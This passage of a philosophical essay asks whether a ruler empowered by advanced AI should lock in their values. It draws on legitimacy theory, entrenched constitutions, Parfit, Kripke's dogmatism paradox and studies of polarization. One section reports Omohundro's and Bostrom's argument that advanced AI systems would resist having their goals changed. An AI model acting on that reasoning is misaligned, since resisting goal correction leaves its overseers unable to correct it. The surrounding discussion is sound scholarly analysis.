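Daniel Viehoff reaches Estlund's conclusion in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) without relying on what qualified people could accept. He starts from the idea that an expert's orders have authority over you when following them makes up for the limits of your own judgement. He argues that in a society where people disagree deeply, citizens will often have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or will have reason to obey different ones, so no expert will have authority over everybody. Advanced AI might weaken this argument where people disagree about facts, but much less where they disagree about values.

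#### A ruler who cares only about outcomes

A ruler might accept all of this as a description of what most people mean by legitimacy and still not care. If all that matters is how well the future goes, the right to rule is at most one more thing to weigh. Suppose the ruler who is 60% sure of their values, and gives a shared process a 40% chance of finding the right ones, counts ruling illegitimately as a loss of 0.1, on a scale where the best future is worth 1. Locking in their values is then worth 0.5 instead of 0.6, which is still more than the 0.4 from sharing power. Estlund, by contrast, holds that a ruler who lacks legitimacy may not lock in their values, however large the gap between the two numbers.

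The stakes also make Estlund's comparison with juries less persuasive. He is willing to accept an unjust tax because a decent process produced it, but he says there must be limits to how much injustice people have to accept. The ruler thinks the whole future is at stake. Estlund also concedes that some people might know better than any democratic procedure could. To someone who cares only about outcomes, that concession seems enough to justify ruling alone.

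Estlund can say that the ruler holds two separate moral beliefs, one about what makes a future good and another that only the outcome matters when people decide who may rule. Estlund observes that anyone who loves the truth should also want the truth about what justifies power. A ruler could be right about what makes a future good but badly wrong about what justifies power, and all the reflection that made them certain may have gone into the first question.

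### Entrenching openness

A ruler who took these arguments seriously might give up power but protect the conditions that let people correct one another. For example, a committed liberal might build machines to enforce a constitution that guarantees free speech and regular elections, and then leave office. A king of Bhutan did something similar, but without the machines.

Parts of Germany's constitution are permanent. Under Article 79 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament can amend most of the text. But paragraph 3 rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Lawmakers have amended the rest more than 60 times since 1949, including once to allow the country to rearm, according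 to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Constitution of the Federal Republic of Germany*.

If the retiring ruler's constitution works like this, the ruler has locked in everything that citizens can't change but has shared power over the rest, because the ruler can't take that power back. How mild the lock-in is depends on what the permanent parts contain. A clause that protects elections is milder than one that sets out the correct way to live, because it leaves later generations free to adopt values the ruler would hate.

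Leaving everything open might be worse. If a majority can vote to abolish elections, the first group to win a large enough majority could lock in its own values. Mill's distinction suggests making permanent the clauses that keep it possible to refute and replace everything else. But the idea that everyone should have a say is itself a moral belief, which Plato rejected, and a ruler who makes it permanent is still deciding that question for everyone.

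The ruler would also be deciding who counts as everyone. If a well-meaning Roman had made the citizens' assemblies permanent, they would have excluded women and slaves. A constitution that guarantees human dignity and rule by the people might similarly exclude digital minds forever if machines enforced it literally. If machines interpreted it generously, someone could take over an election by making a billion copies of one voter. Either way, the ruler's understanding of a few words could settle one of the most important questions about the future.

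#### Who can change the permanent clauses

People have always had some way to change or replace human constitutions. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior says that the drafters meant the Basic Law to be provisional until Germany reunified, and that Article 146 provides for replacing it with a new constitution. In 1990, East Germany instead joined under the Basic Law. Lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution could drop the principles that Article 79 protects. Even if it couldn't, judges might reinterpret those principles, or citizens might overthrow the system.

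Legal scholars worry about that last possibility. Yaniv Roznai's *Necrocracy or Democracy?* discusses the objections that unamendable clauses let the dead rule the living and encourage revolution by leaving people no lawful way to change them. Pozsár-Szentmiklósy's review of Silvia Suteu's 2021 book on these clauses notes the concern that they do not always strengthen democracy. If an AI enforced the constitution, people could not even revolt, so a clause that looks modest in Germany would be far more rigid.

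A ruler who locks in rules could include a way to change them. Richard Albert (2017), in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, points out that entrenchment comes in degrees and argues for giving citizens a way to undo it. For example, changing a protected clause might require three large majorities, each a generation apart. Suppose a passing panic gives a bad proposal a 5% chance of winning any one vote, and that the votes are independent. It then has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of winning all three. A proposal that reflects a lasting change of mind, with a 90% chance each time, would pass about 73% of the time. The system could correct mistakes, though slowly, and the machines would need to enforce the procedure for changing the rules as faithfully as the rules themselves.

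#### Leaving no fingerprints

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares, who has led an AI safety research institute, expects that a small group may have to use advanced AI to stop anyone from destroying the world. He thinks it would be wrong for that group to then decide how the future should go. In his view, the group should remove the immediate danger, make no lasting decisions while still under pressure, and then leave that decision to some process that lets civilisation mature. He compares locking in today's values to the Romans locking in theirs. He also thinks an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future would turn out badly, because it would make today's opinions permanent.

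Soares accepts that a small group may act without permission in an emergency, but not that ending the emergency entitles them to choose the outcome. Yudkowsky's rule casts doubt even on acting without permission, since people who want power are prone to believe that only they can prevent disaster. One commenter replied to Soares that it was too early to give up on international agreement, and pointed out that countries have negotiated some arms control treaties in under five years. Soares also lets the group choose the process it hands control to, which can amount to choosing the outcome.

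Another commenter raised the problem that keeping the future free also leaves open the possibility that someone will torture people in it. Even so, the commenter would most dread being offered a button that ended all suffering but locked in their own opinions about what makes life go well. A ruler could try to forbid only torture and leave everything else open, but this would require a permanent definition of torture and machines watching everywhere to enforce it. Whoever controlled the machines would have a great deal of power.

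Coherent extrapolated volition is roughly what someone would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares suspects, in a footnote, that acting on his own would lead to much the same future as acting on humanity's, perhaps because his would hand the decision to humanity. Many rulers might say the same about themselves, and the simulated thinkers who reached different equilibria are a reason to doubt them. But a ruler who really believes it has little reason to keep control, since they should lose almost nothing by letting humanity reflect for itself. A ruler who hesitates presumably expects their own reflection to end somewhere that other people's would not.

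## Whether a change of values counts as learning or as corruption

Two rulers who both expect their values to change over the next hundred years could reach opposite decisions about whether to lock in their current ones. A ruler who sees the change as learning has reason to leave the question open, because their later self will know better, but one who sees it as corruption has reason to settle it now, while they still hold the values they trust.

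The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's rule that you ought to believe something now if you know you will believe it later, since later selves are usually better informed. But the rule has exceptions. People write reminders because they expect to forget things, and they limit how much money they take to a bar because they expect their judgement to get worse. A ruler has to decide whether their later self will be better informed or have worse judgement.

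### Parfit's Russian

Derek Parfit imagined a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, whatever he says later, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks for her consent. She refuses, because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her from it. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes the story and criticises it.

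Parfit approves of her refusal. He thought a chain of memories, intentions and character traits makes you the same person over time, and that this chain can be stronger or weaker. After a big enough change, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self.

Beck objects that Parfit also thinks one person's promise cannot bind another. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man was giving away another man's land. The wife will also have changed over twenty years, so by the same reasoning her promise may no longer bind her.

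A ruler who locks in their values also binds their later self. If that later self is effectively a stranger, the ruler is imposing their values on a stranger, as well as on everyone else. If it is still the same person, it is hard to see why they should lose the right to change their mind. An AI system could reliably enforce the younger self's values, but that wouldn't explain why those values should take priority.

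The Russian's arrangement also ignores why he changed his mind. If he has simply got used to being rich, his wife is right to refuse. But suppose he has seen moneylenders take the land of newly freed peasants nearby, and now wants to put his own land in a trust for his peasants instead of giving it to them outright. He has learned something that his younger self would have wanted to know, but her promise still requires her to refuse. He could have asked her to refuse unless he gave a reason that his younger self would have respected and the change didn't make him any richer. A ruler could give an AI system a similar instruction.

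Parfit's Russian binds himself in order to give something up. A ruler who wants to share power, but fears that years of ruling will change their mind, could share it immediately for the same reason. Fear that their values will decay leads a ruler to seek permanent control only if those values require them to stay in charge.

### Why agents protect their goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost any advanced AI system would try to stop people from changing its goals. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It would resist anyone who tried to make it want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. It might be content after the change, but it has to judge the change by the goal it has now. Nick Bostrom makes the same argument, and suggests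 that software agents may care more about preserving their goals than about surviving, since a successor with the same goals could carry on their work.

This reasoning also applies to a ruler with a specific goal. A ruler whose ultimate aim is a world full of devout believers can predict that there will be fewer believers if they lose their own faith, so they have a reason to make sure they never lose it. They have this reason even if they are wrong about religion or uncertain about it.

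Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions in which an agent would change its goals. According to Self-Aware Systems, a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a company's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals to avoid destruction. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. But a secure ruler isn't poor or defeated and rarely needs anyone's trust, so most of the reasons for changing fixed goals don't apply. The main remaining exception is an agent with goals about its own goals, such as a person who wants to become more compassionate.

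The argument for protecting one's goals has different implications for a ruler who wants to do good de dicto, meaning whatever is in fact best. Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, and expects intelligent agents to keep revising their subgoals as they learn. For this ruler, spreading the faith is a subgoal, because it is their current estimate of what is best. Being their best estimate so far is no reason to make it permanent. The ruler should protect their desire to do what is best and their ability to work out what that is. Losing either would be corruption by their own standards, but a change in their estimate might be the learning they hoped for.

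Rulers may not know whether they want to spread their faith for its own sake or because they believe it is true. The test is whether they would want to go on spreading it if it turned out to be false. But a ruler who is certain the faith is true may see no practical difference between the two goals.

### Kripke's dogmatist

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a paradox about this kind of certainty in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year:

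1. I know that something is true.
2. So any evidence against it is evidence against a truth, and must be misleading.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. So I can disregard all future evidence against what I know.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I know that my car is in the parking lot. Then Doug, a reliable colleague, tells me he saw a car just like mine being towed. By the dogmatist's reasoning, I can ignore him, then a call from the towing company, and then my own failure to find the car.

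Harman replied that new evidence can take away knowledge. I knew where my car was before Doug spoke, but afterwards I may not, and then I no longer know that his report is misleading. Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* illustrates this with numbers. Suppose knowing something requires at least 95% confidence, and you start with 96%. Strong evidence against your belief lowers your confidence below 95%, so you can't use your earlier knowledge to dismiss that evidence. Similarly, a ruler who has just heard a powerful objection can't dismiss it by citing what they knew before hearing it.

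Simpson argues in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (2024) that the dogmatist goes wrong before any evidence arrives. For example, Elena knows there is an exam tomorrow because her teacher told the class, but she also realises that she would believe a trustworthy friend who said it was off. So she knows about the exam, but isn't in a position to know that all evidence against it would be misleading. A ruler could ask what criticism would make them reconsider. If they can name any, they have admitted that they can't dismiss all criticism in advance.

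#### Keeping critics away

Kripke pointed out that a quick-thinking dogmatist could avoid Harman's reply by making sure they never came across the evidence. Beddor distinguishes planning to ignore critics from hiring an "epistemic bodyguard" to keep them away.

He thinks it is never rational to plan to ignore critics, and explains why with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. You know this already, so you can't rationally intend to drink. Similarly, if you know it will be irrational to ignore a good objection when you hear one, you can't rationally intend to ignore it.

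Beddor uses I. J. Good's 1967 theorem to show what is wrong with hiring the bodyguard. If you can get evidence without giving anything up and will respond to it rationally, getting it before you decide never lowers the expected value of your decision, and raises it if the evidence might lead you to choose better.

To take an illustrative case, suppose a ruler is 90% sure of their values. Locking them in is worth 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong, and sharing power is worth 0.8 either way. A ruler who hears nobody will lock in their values, with an expected value of 0.9. Now suppose they first listen to the best critics, who have a 60% chance of producing a serious objection if the ruler is wrong and a 10% chance if the ruler is right. The chance of a serious objection is

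0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15.

If the ruler hears one, they become only 60% sure and share power. Otherwise they become about 95% sure and lock in their values. The expected value is now

0.81 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.93,

where 0.81 is the chance that the ruler is right and hears no serious objection. Listening is worth an extra 0.03, but only if the ruler does it before deciding.

A ruler who was 100% certain would gain nothing by listening to critics, but would also have no need to protect their own belief from them, since nothing could change their mind. They might still silence critics to stop them from persuading other people.

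The theorem doesn't apply to people who respond badly to evidence. Beddor accepts that it is sensible to avoid a website if you tend to believe too much of what you read there. In the example above, if there is more than about a 3% chance that critics would trick the ruler into locking in worthless values, the ruler does better not to listen. So a ruler who distrusts their own future judgement can make a reasonable case for the bodyguard, but they should also ask why they trust their current judgement enough to make it permanent.

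*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) defends the dogmatist. If an airport guard knows that a passenger is unarmed, screening him achieves nothing. Likewise, if your belief is true and you only want to avoid losing it, you should ignore everything said against it. However, the paper distinguishes what people should do given the facts from what they should do given what they know. A dying woman should drink from the cup in front of her if it contains a cure, but that doesn't help her if she doesn't know what is in it. A ruler with the right values may be in the same position, because ignoring critics would be right but they can't tell that it is. Calvin's defence of persecution by those who are in fact right had the same problem.

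#### Objections that add up

Harman's reply works for strong evidence, but most objections are too weak to overturn a confident belief individually. Suppose a ruler is 99% sure of their values and hears an objection that is twice as likely to come up if they are wrong as if they are right. They should now be about 98% sure, a change that seems too small to matter. But after ten independent objections of this strength, they should be less than 9% sure. If they dismiss each one and go back to 99% before hearing the next, the objections never accumulate.

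Ignoring evidence that doesn't fit is sometimes good practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using droplets, and left out results that were far from the value he thought plausible. He won a Nobel Prize in 1923. The philosopher Rachel Fraser thinks this kind of reasoning is viciously circular. A defender might compare it to removing stray pieces from a jigsaw once the others fit. But other physicists could repeat Millikan's experiment and would have found out if he had thrown away the wrong results. Nobody could check a ruler's decisions this way after a lock-in.

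### Ideas that spread because they persuade

A ruler who listens to everyone may eventually hear something persuasive but wrong. In 2024, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, described this danger by comparing value systems with the one a person would reach if their reflection went perfectly. A value system is good for that person if it is at least half as valuable as the ideal one, and bad if it is at most 1% as valuable. It is viral if merely considering it gives the person a more than 50% chance of adopting it permanently. The researcher calls a value system that is both viral and bad a trap.

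Good reflection requires people to consider enough ideas to find a good one while avoiding every trap. For illustration, suppose each new value system has a 1 in 100 chance of being good and a 1 in 200 chance of being a trap. Someone who considers 200 of them has about an 87% chance of finding at least one good one, but also a 63% chance of meeting at least one trap. Avoiding persuasive ideas wouldn't solve this, because the best ideas are probably persuasive too. People have to tell good ideas from traps without considering either closely enough to be caught.

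#### How caution can close a mind

A cautious ruler might first ban things that nobody would defend, such as flashing images that make people believe whatever they hear next. They might then ask an AI adviser to warn them about arguments that persuade by trickery. The adviser could use a check like the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, and flag any argument that reliably makes copies of the ruler give up their deepest values. But a correct argument against those values would have the same effect, and would be more likely to be flagged the more convincing it was. The ruler would end up hearing only criticism that had failed to persuade the copies, and might conclude that their critics had nothing good to say.

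A better test would examine how an argument persuades people, whatever conclusion they reach. Joe Carlsmith discusses Carl Shulman's suggestion to be suspicious of any method that would have worked equally well for a different message. If a brilliant speaker could have convinced you of anything, being convinced by them is little evidence for what they said. But Carlsmith thinks this test misses some cases. He imagines a novel with no false claims or bad logic that regularly turns altruists into egoists. It works because of what it says, and readers believe afterwards that it has shown them a better way to live. An altruist who hasn't read it might call it brainwashing. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to settle whether the readers or the altruist are right.

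#### Proposed safeguards

The Alignment Research Center researcher suggested simulating people as they consider a new idea, and looking inside the simulated brains to see whether the people followed the argument or the idea exploited some weakness. One commenter doubted that anyone could list all the legitimate ways of changing a person's mind in advance. The commenter proposed checking whether the person could still be talked out of the new belief, because traps are so dangerous when people can't leave them.

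Another possibility is to listen only to value systems that include a commitment to keep listening. A person who adopted one of these by mistake could still correct it, though the commenter who suggested this suspected that the test would miss subtler traps. Rulers who applied the test to their own plans would have to reject lock-in, since a constitution that forbids anyone to reconsider it would fail.

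Cryptography might also help. A zero-knowledge proof lets one person show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Someone who had found a new value system could perhaps prove that it had some desirable property, and the ruler could check this before risking exposure to the rest of it. But the ruler would still have to decide which properties are desirable.

MacAskill suggested running many different reflection processes in separate parts of the universe. If 10 out of 100 ended well and the other 90 fell into traps, moral trade might still secure about 90% of what people in the successful ones wanted. A ruler could try this only by giving up control over the separate parts, even if each were filled with copies of the ruler, because otherwise any trap the ruler fell into would affect everyone.

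### Editing one's own mind

Rulers may one day be able to change their beliefs directly. Forethought notes that people can now change their beliefs only clumsily, by changing their friends, what they read, or what drugs they take. Direct changes would be easiest for digital people, whose beliefs and preferences would be stored in code or in the connection strengths of a neural network. Biological people might eventually be able to do the same through precise changes to the brain.

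Someone who edits their mind in this way can do what Kripke's dogmatist only planned to do. On the standard mathematical account of learning, a belief held with 100% confidence never changes, whatever the evidence. A ruler who gave themselves that much confidence in their faith could let critics say anything without risk of losing it. Beddor's argument about the toxin doesn't rule this out, because he distinguishes intending to drink the toxin from taking steps to make sure you will, such as visiting a hypnotist. Good's theorem still gives the ruler a reason not to make the edit, because they would give up the chance to learn something useful. However, the ruler could be persuaded by that reason only before making the edit.

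A ruler might want to obey a religious teacher and also want to keep that desire. Such a preference is hard to undo because the ruler would first have to want to undo it. Omohundro's chess robot protects its goal only because losing it would mean less chess, so it would give up the goal if shown that doing so would lead to more chess. The ruler's wish to keep the preference doesn't depend on consequences in this way, so new facts are much less likely to change it.

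The people who make such changes need not be fanatics. Forethought suggests that communities might strongly pressure their members to make their abhorrence of racism or communism unshakeable. A well-meaning ruler might make their own opposition to racism unshakeable to reassure their subjects. This might prevent terrible things, but it would also fix the ruler's present idea of what counts as racism, including any mistakes in it.

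A ruler could also close their mind gradually without meaning to. Suppose they remove their guilt so that they can think more calmly about hard decisions. Afterwards they feel fine and see no reason to bring the guilt back, even though it might have helped them notice that something was wrong. The ruler who decides whether to keep an edit has already been changed by it. They could guard against this by making edits expire unless an unedited copy of themselves agrees to renew them, although the copy might also reject improvements.

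### Which later self to trust

An unedited copy of a ruler could judge whether the ruler has improved. More sophisticated subjectivists would leave the judgment to an idealised self who knows everything relevant and has thought it all through. Carlsmith has been attracted to this view, but doubts that any single idealised self has the authority to decide.

Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This other Joe wants a world full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns, and he can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies, but the other Joe gravely tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether the other Joe has found something precious or gone badly wrong.

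To find out whether a change in his values was learning or corruption, the ruler would need to know which way of idealising himself is correct. Full information isn't enough, because facts alone don't tell him how to settle conflicts between his values, and learning the facts in a different order might lead him to different values. He can't safely rely on the method he prefers now, because people can be wrong about methods. Some would choose one that fixed their beliefs early and left them permanently ignorant. Approval from his idealised self is a weak test, because almost any method can pass it. For example, someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well be grateful for the brainwashing.

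Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are at most advisers. He can learn a great deal from them, but he has to decide how far to follow them. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self and try to become someone else.

A ruler can't claim that reflection has justified their values just because they now approve of how they reached them, since a brainwashed ruler would approve too. This gives them one good reason to stay open to changing those values. But they also seem free to stop reflecting wherever they like, since no later self has the authority to make them go on. One commenter argued that people with firm convictions have something to lose by deferring to a reflective process they don't understand, and that reflection matters to someone only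 as much as they expect it to change their mind. Carlsmith agreed that some caution about this may be reasonable for everyone.

Another commenter suggested changing in small steps, with each version of yourself approving the next. This would let a ruler understand each change, which would be much safer than handing everything over to a galaxy-sized mind. Many small steps could still lead somewhere terrible. The ruler could keep earlier versions of themselves to consult, as long as those versions had no veto, because a veto would let the earliest and least informed version block any change.

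Carlsmith thinks some actions would be mistakes for him even if the people he could plausibly become disagreed about much else. Torturing cats is one, because hardly any of those people would want to do it. A ruler could use the same test to rule out some policies, but it would restrain a deeply cruel ruler less, because most of their possible later selves might also be cruel.

If Carlsmith is right, people partly create their values by choosing, and a ruler who stops reflecting has made one such choice for themselves. Locking in the result would make that choice for everyone else too. Carlsmith's view doesn't rule this out, because he judges rulers by their own standards, and some rulers may not care whether other people get to choose. But a ruler who accepts his view can no longer claim to be protecting the truth from people who would lose it.

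## Whether longer thought makes people less sure or more sure

A ruler who keeps reflecting can't know in advance where it will lead, but might want to know whether reflection usually makes people more open or more certain. Psychologists and political scientists have tested this in experiments ranging from a few minutes of solitary thought to a long weekend of debate. The results depend a great deal on how people reflect.

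Most of these experiments measured how extreme people's attitudes became, usually on a scale from strong opposition to strong support. Extremity isn't the same as certainty, since someone can be completely sure of a moderate view. More extreme attitudes can also favour sharing power. If thinking pushes people further in the direction they already lean, a ruler who leans slightly towards sharing power will come to support it more strongly.

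### Thinking alone

The psychologist Abraham Tesser spent years studying what happens when people just think about something. In an experiment he published with Sadler in 1973, participants had a partner who came across as either likeable or dislikeable. Some then thought about their partner, while others did something distracting. Although they had learned nothing new, those who had time to think liked the likeable partner more, and the dislikeable partner less, than those who were distracted.

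According to Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), Tesser's explanation is that thinking about something makes people's beliefs about it fit better with their overall feeling about it. Someone who dislikes a colleague might remember another of his annoying habits, then decide that a favour he once did them was really an attempt to impress the boss. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) explored the possibility that extra time also makes people more confident in the thoughts they already have. Rulers often state their views in speeches, and Downing and his co-authors suspected that expressing an attitude repeatedly also makes it more extreme.

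Other researchers have found the same effect many times, but it can be small. Min (2005), in *Message-induced polarization and depolarization*, asked people about alcohol and food. Just thinking about the topic made their attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing their reasons made them slightly less so. The effect seems to be weaker when people have more to think about. In one experiment, thinking made a clear difference to people who had four items of information to consider, but no significant difference to people who had eight. A ruler with a good AI adviser would have far more than eight, so these results may overstate the danger.

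#### Evidence that points both ways

A ruler would also have to deal with conflicting evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied this in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. From a class survey of 151, they chose 48 Stanford undergraduates with strong and consistent views on the death penalty, half in favor and half opposed. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both.

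On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that agreed with them as 3.1 points better conducted than the other one. Opponents preferred the study on their own side by 1.8 points. Reading the same mixed evidence apparently increased the disagreement between the two groups. Afterward, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more supportive, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points more opposed.

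The students had reacted differently at first. After seeing only a study's main finding, both groups said their views had moved toward it, including supporters who had just read that the death penalty doesn't deter anyone. But after those supporters had read the details and criticisms and written about them, they said the same study had made them more supportive. The extra thought seems to have helped them reject an unwelcome result.

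Edwards and Smith (1996, *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*) found in two experiments that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with, and use much of that time looking for ways to refute them. A ruler who spends whole days on their critics' best arguments could therefore seem very open-minded, even to themselves, while using much of that time to look for refutations.

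However, the evidence that people really become more extreme is much weaker than these results suggest. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people. They found almost the same bias in how people rated the studies, and the attitude changes people reported were two to three times as large as in the original. This time, the two sides said they were moving apart even before they had read the details. But Guess and Coppock think two flaws in the original experiment make its conclusion unreliable.

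One flaw is that the students estimated how much their own views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on capital punishment when they asked people to report their own change. But when researchers have recorded people's opinions before and after, no replication has found that mixed evidence polarizes them. The other flaw is that every student read both studies, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw on each side, both supporters and opponents moved towards the side the evidence favoured. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence occasionally makes moderate people extreme. In other cases, people who had no real opinion were just forming one.

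This is mostly good news, because people with strong views can still learn from evidence they dislike. But a ruler deciding whether to lock in their values will probably ask whether reflection has confirmed those values. The students answered a very similar question, and they seem to have answered it badly. A ruler could feel that a decade of thought had made them much surer, even if a record of their earlier opinions would show hardly any change.

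#### When moving apart is reasonable

Even if mixed evidence does drive people apart, they may be evaluating it without bias, as Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*. Suppose one ruler trusts studies that compare neighbouring countries, while another trusts studies that follow a single country over time. If the two kinds of study disagree, each ruler should move towards the result from the method they trust. They could easily end up further apart without either making a mistake.

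The danger comes when a ruler uses their existing opinion to decide which studies to trust, then counts those studies as support for the opinion. Suppose a ruler is 80% sure of something, and each new study has a 70% chance of reaching the right conclusion. A study in their favour should make them about 90% sure, and a study against them should then take them back to 80%. If they find some reason to dismiss the second study, they stay at 90%. After ten such pairs they will be more than 99.99% sure, although the evidence was evenly split and should have left them at 80%.

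A ruler who reflects for centuries will come across many more than ten pairs of conflicting arguments, so even a mild form of this habit could eventually make them certain of almost anything.

### Thinking with a prompt

People may reflect better if someone tells them how. In a 1984 study, *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with extra instructions for some participants. Telling one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. They told another group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion, and this group rated the two studies much more evenly.

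The doubts about how the original experiment measured attitude change apply to this version too. But Guess and Coppock did reproduce the bias in people's ratings, and the second instruction reduced that bias. Most sincere rulers would presumably tell themselves to be objective and probably believe they had succeeded. The second instruction is more useful and easy to follow, and it resembles Bayle's advice to imagine that a familiar practice was new. A ruler who has just rejected an argument for sharing power could ask whether they would accept an equally good argument for keeping it.

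Another approach is to get people to notice how little they know. People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain in detail how a policy would produce its effects. Participants realised they understood the policy less well than they had thought, and their opinions of it became more moderate. Listing reasons for their opinions didn't have this effect.

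Asking rulers to explain how their policies work probably wouldn't reliably moderate their views. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants, having published their plans in advance. None of the main effects was statistically significant. People again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions stayed just as extreme. *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, also lists a larger 2023 study by Walker and colleagues, which found that people who explained their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions. Only about half of the papers that researchers have tried to replicate in the social and behavioural sciences have been replicated successfully.

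The part of the result that did hold up is that people can discover they don't understand how a policy works and still support it as strongly as before. A ruler might admit they have no idea how their constitution would affect people in a thousand years and still be sure it was right. This would make sense if their support never depended on the details. For example, someone who thinks a religious law is good because God commanded it can support it without knowing what effect it has on crime.

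Crawford and Ruscio confirmed an older finding that people hold a belief more strongly after they justify it. This seems to conflict with Min's result, in which analysing reasons made people slightly less extreme. The results may differ because defending a conclusion is different from examining it, though neither study was designed to settle this. A ruler who asks an AI adviser for the best case for their plans is defending a conclusion.

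### Practice at moral reasoning

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and members of the public, and few had much training in ethical reasoning. A ruler with unlimited time could become an expert, but the evidence from professional philosophers is not encouraging.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers' moral judgements depend on the order in which they consider cases, which should be irrelevant. In one case, you can save five people from a runaway train by pushing one person in front of it. In another, you can save them by flipping a switch that sends the train towards one person on another track. People who consider the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly afterwards. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else.

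The philosophers then had to say whether they accepted some general moral principles, and the order of the earlier cases also influenced their answers. They seem to have chosen their principles based on what they had just said about the cases. Ruth and Omar, the imagined rulers who made different early choices and judged everything else accordingly, could have reached different conclusions only because they considered things in a different order. Training in philosophy might even make the problem worse, if it helps people build a convincing theory around an accidental first reaction.

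In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't make them any harder to sway. Philosophers who said they were experts on these questions, or that they had a stable opinion beforehand, were swayed just as easily. So a ruler can't assume that their judgement is stable because it feels stable.

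These studies used a few artificial puzzles and a short delay. Philosophers may still be better than other people at spotting a bad argument or noticing a consideration that everyone else has missed. A ruler who knew about the problem might also be able to fix it, for example by having many copies of themselves consider the cases in different orders.

Experts do change their minds when they have good evidence. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) studied 1,096 psychologists and found that they revised their beliefs about psychological effects a good deal after seeing replication results, though not as much as they should have. But nobody can check a ruler's values the way other laboratories can check a psychologist's beliefs.

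### Thinking in groups

Other people can point out mistakes a ruler would never notice alone, or reassure the ruler that there aren't any. Two American experiments illustrate the difference.

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. After talking to people from their own city, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers add that the members of each group also came to agree with one another more.

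Sunstein gives two explanations. People in a group that mostly agrees hear many arguments for their own side, some of them new, and very few against it. They also compare themselves with the others and shift to fit in. Ten advisers who all favour permanent rule might each know a different argument for it. By the end of the meeting, each would have heard ten arguments for it and none against, and could reasonably feel that the case was stronger than they had realised.

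The other experiment, America in One Room, took place in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 526 registered voters, selected to represent the whole country, spent a long weekend discussing 47 policy proposals. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part. Republicans and Democrats began deeply divided over 26 of the proposals and ended the weekend closer together on 22 of those. On 20 of the 26, the change differed significantly from the change in the control group.

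Participants with the strongest views moved too. Some of this would have happened anyway, because people who start at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but these participants moved significantly more than the control group on all 26 proposals. Democrats also felt about 13 points warmer towards Republicans on a 100-point scale, and Republicans about 14 points warmer towards Democrats. The people who had started with the most extreme opinions warmed the most.

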